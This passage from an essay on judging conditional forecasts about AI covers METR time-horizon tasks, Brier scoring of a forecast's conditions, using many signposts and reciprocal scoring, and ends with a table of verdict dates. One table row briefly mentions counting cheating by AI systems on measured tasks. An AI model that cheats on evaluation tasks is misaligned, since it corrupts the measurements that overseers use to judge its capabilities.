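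*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The added tasks may raise the longest horizon that can be measured, but they also change what the horizon measures. Someone whose forecast fails on the new tasks could argue that the results are no longer comparable with earlier ones.

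Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), thinks such tests overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. He points to data from OpenAI and Google, whose employees use AI on messier tasks. METR could name data of this kind as a fallback in case the original measure breaks down, but it would depend on the companies to keep publishing the data.

### Partial remedies

The simplest improvement is to score a forecast of the condition as well. Lifland and colleagues could state the probability that no substantial slowdown will occur. If they said 90% and a slowdown came, they would receive a Brier score of 0.81. This would discourage forecasters from attracting attention with dramatic claims whose conditions they privately consider unlikely, but it would not show whether the claims were right.

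Using many conditions makes it more likely that some forecasts can be tested. If a forecaster names ten independent signposts, each with a 40% chance, she can expect about four to occur, and the chance that none does is only 0.6%. But conditions in AI are rarely independent, and a long pause could prevent most of them at once. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes another benefit of using many conditions, which is that readers can compare which ones matter most to different people.

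Conditions set nearer in time resolve sooner but are usually less informative about the distant outcome. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, the best question for 2050 was almost twice as informative as the best for 2030. The 2022 tournament gives another reason for caution, since forecasters' accuracy on its early questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about extinction.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting each other's judgements. It doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it can be used even for forecasts about extinction or conditions that never occur. But it can reward forecasters for repeating a shared mistake. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. A superforecaster who privately thought the chance was 30% would have scored better under reciprocal scoring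 by predicting the group's figure, even though her own estimate was closer to the truth.

If no blackout occurs, none of these methods tests the 0.7 probability. Forecasters can at least set a date by which someone must record each conditional forecast as right, wrong or untested, or score it if it is a probability. They should also decide beforehand what would count as the condition not being met.

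| Forecast | What to settle now | When to give a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures: an AI that replaces the best researchers in 2027 | How long a pause counts as a substantial slowdown | 31 December 2027, plus any time added for short pauses |
| Expert panel: AGI in 2050, if most members agree by 2100 | Overall probabilities for earlier dates | 2030, 2040 and 2050 |
| METR staff: future time horizons | Which tasks are comparable, and how to count cheating | The date named in each forecast |

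An "untested" verdict stops supporters from claiming that the forecast would have come true without a pause, and critics from citing an uneventful year as a refutation. It also shows how much of a forecaster's record rests on results. If someone has made ten bold conditional forecasts and eight are untested, only the other two can be used to judge their accuracy.
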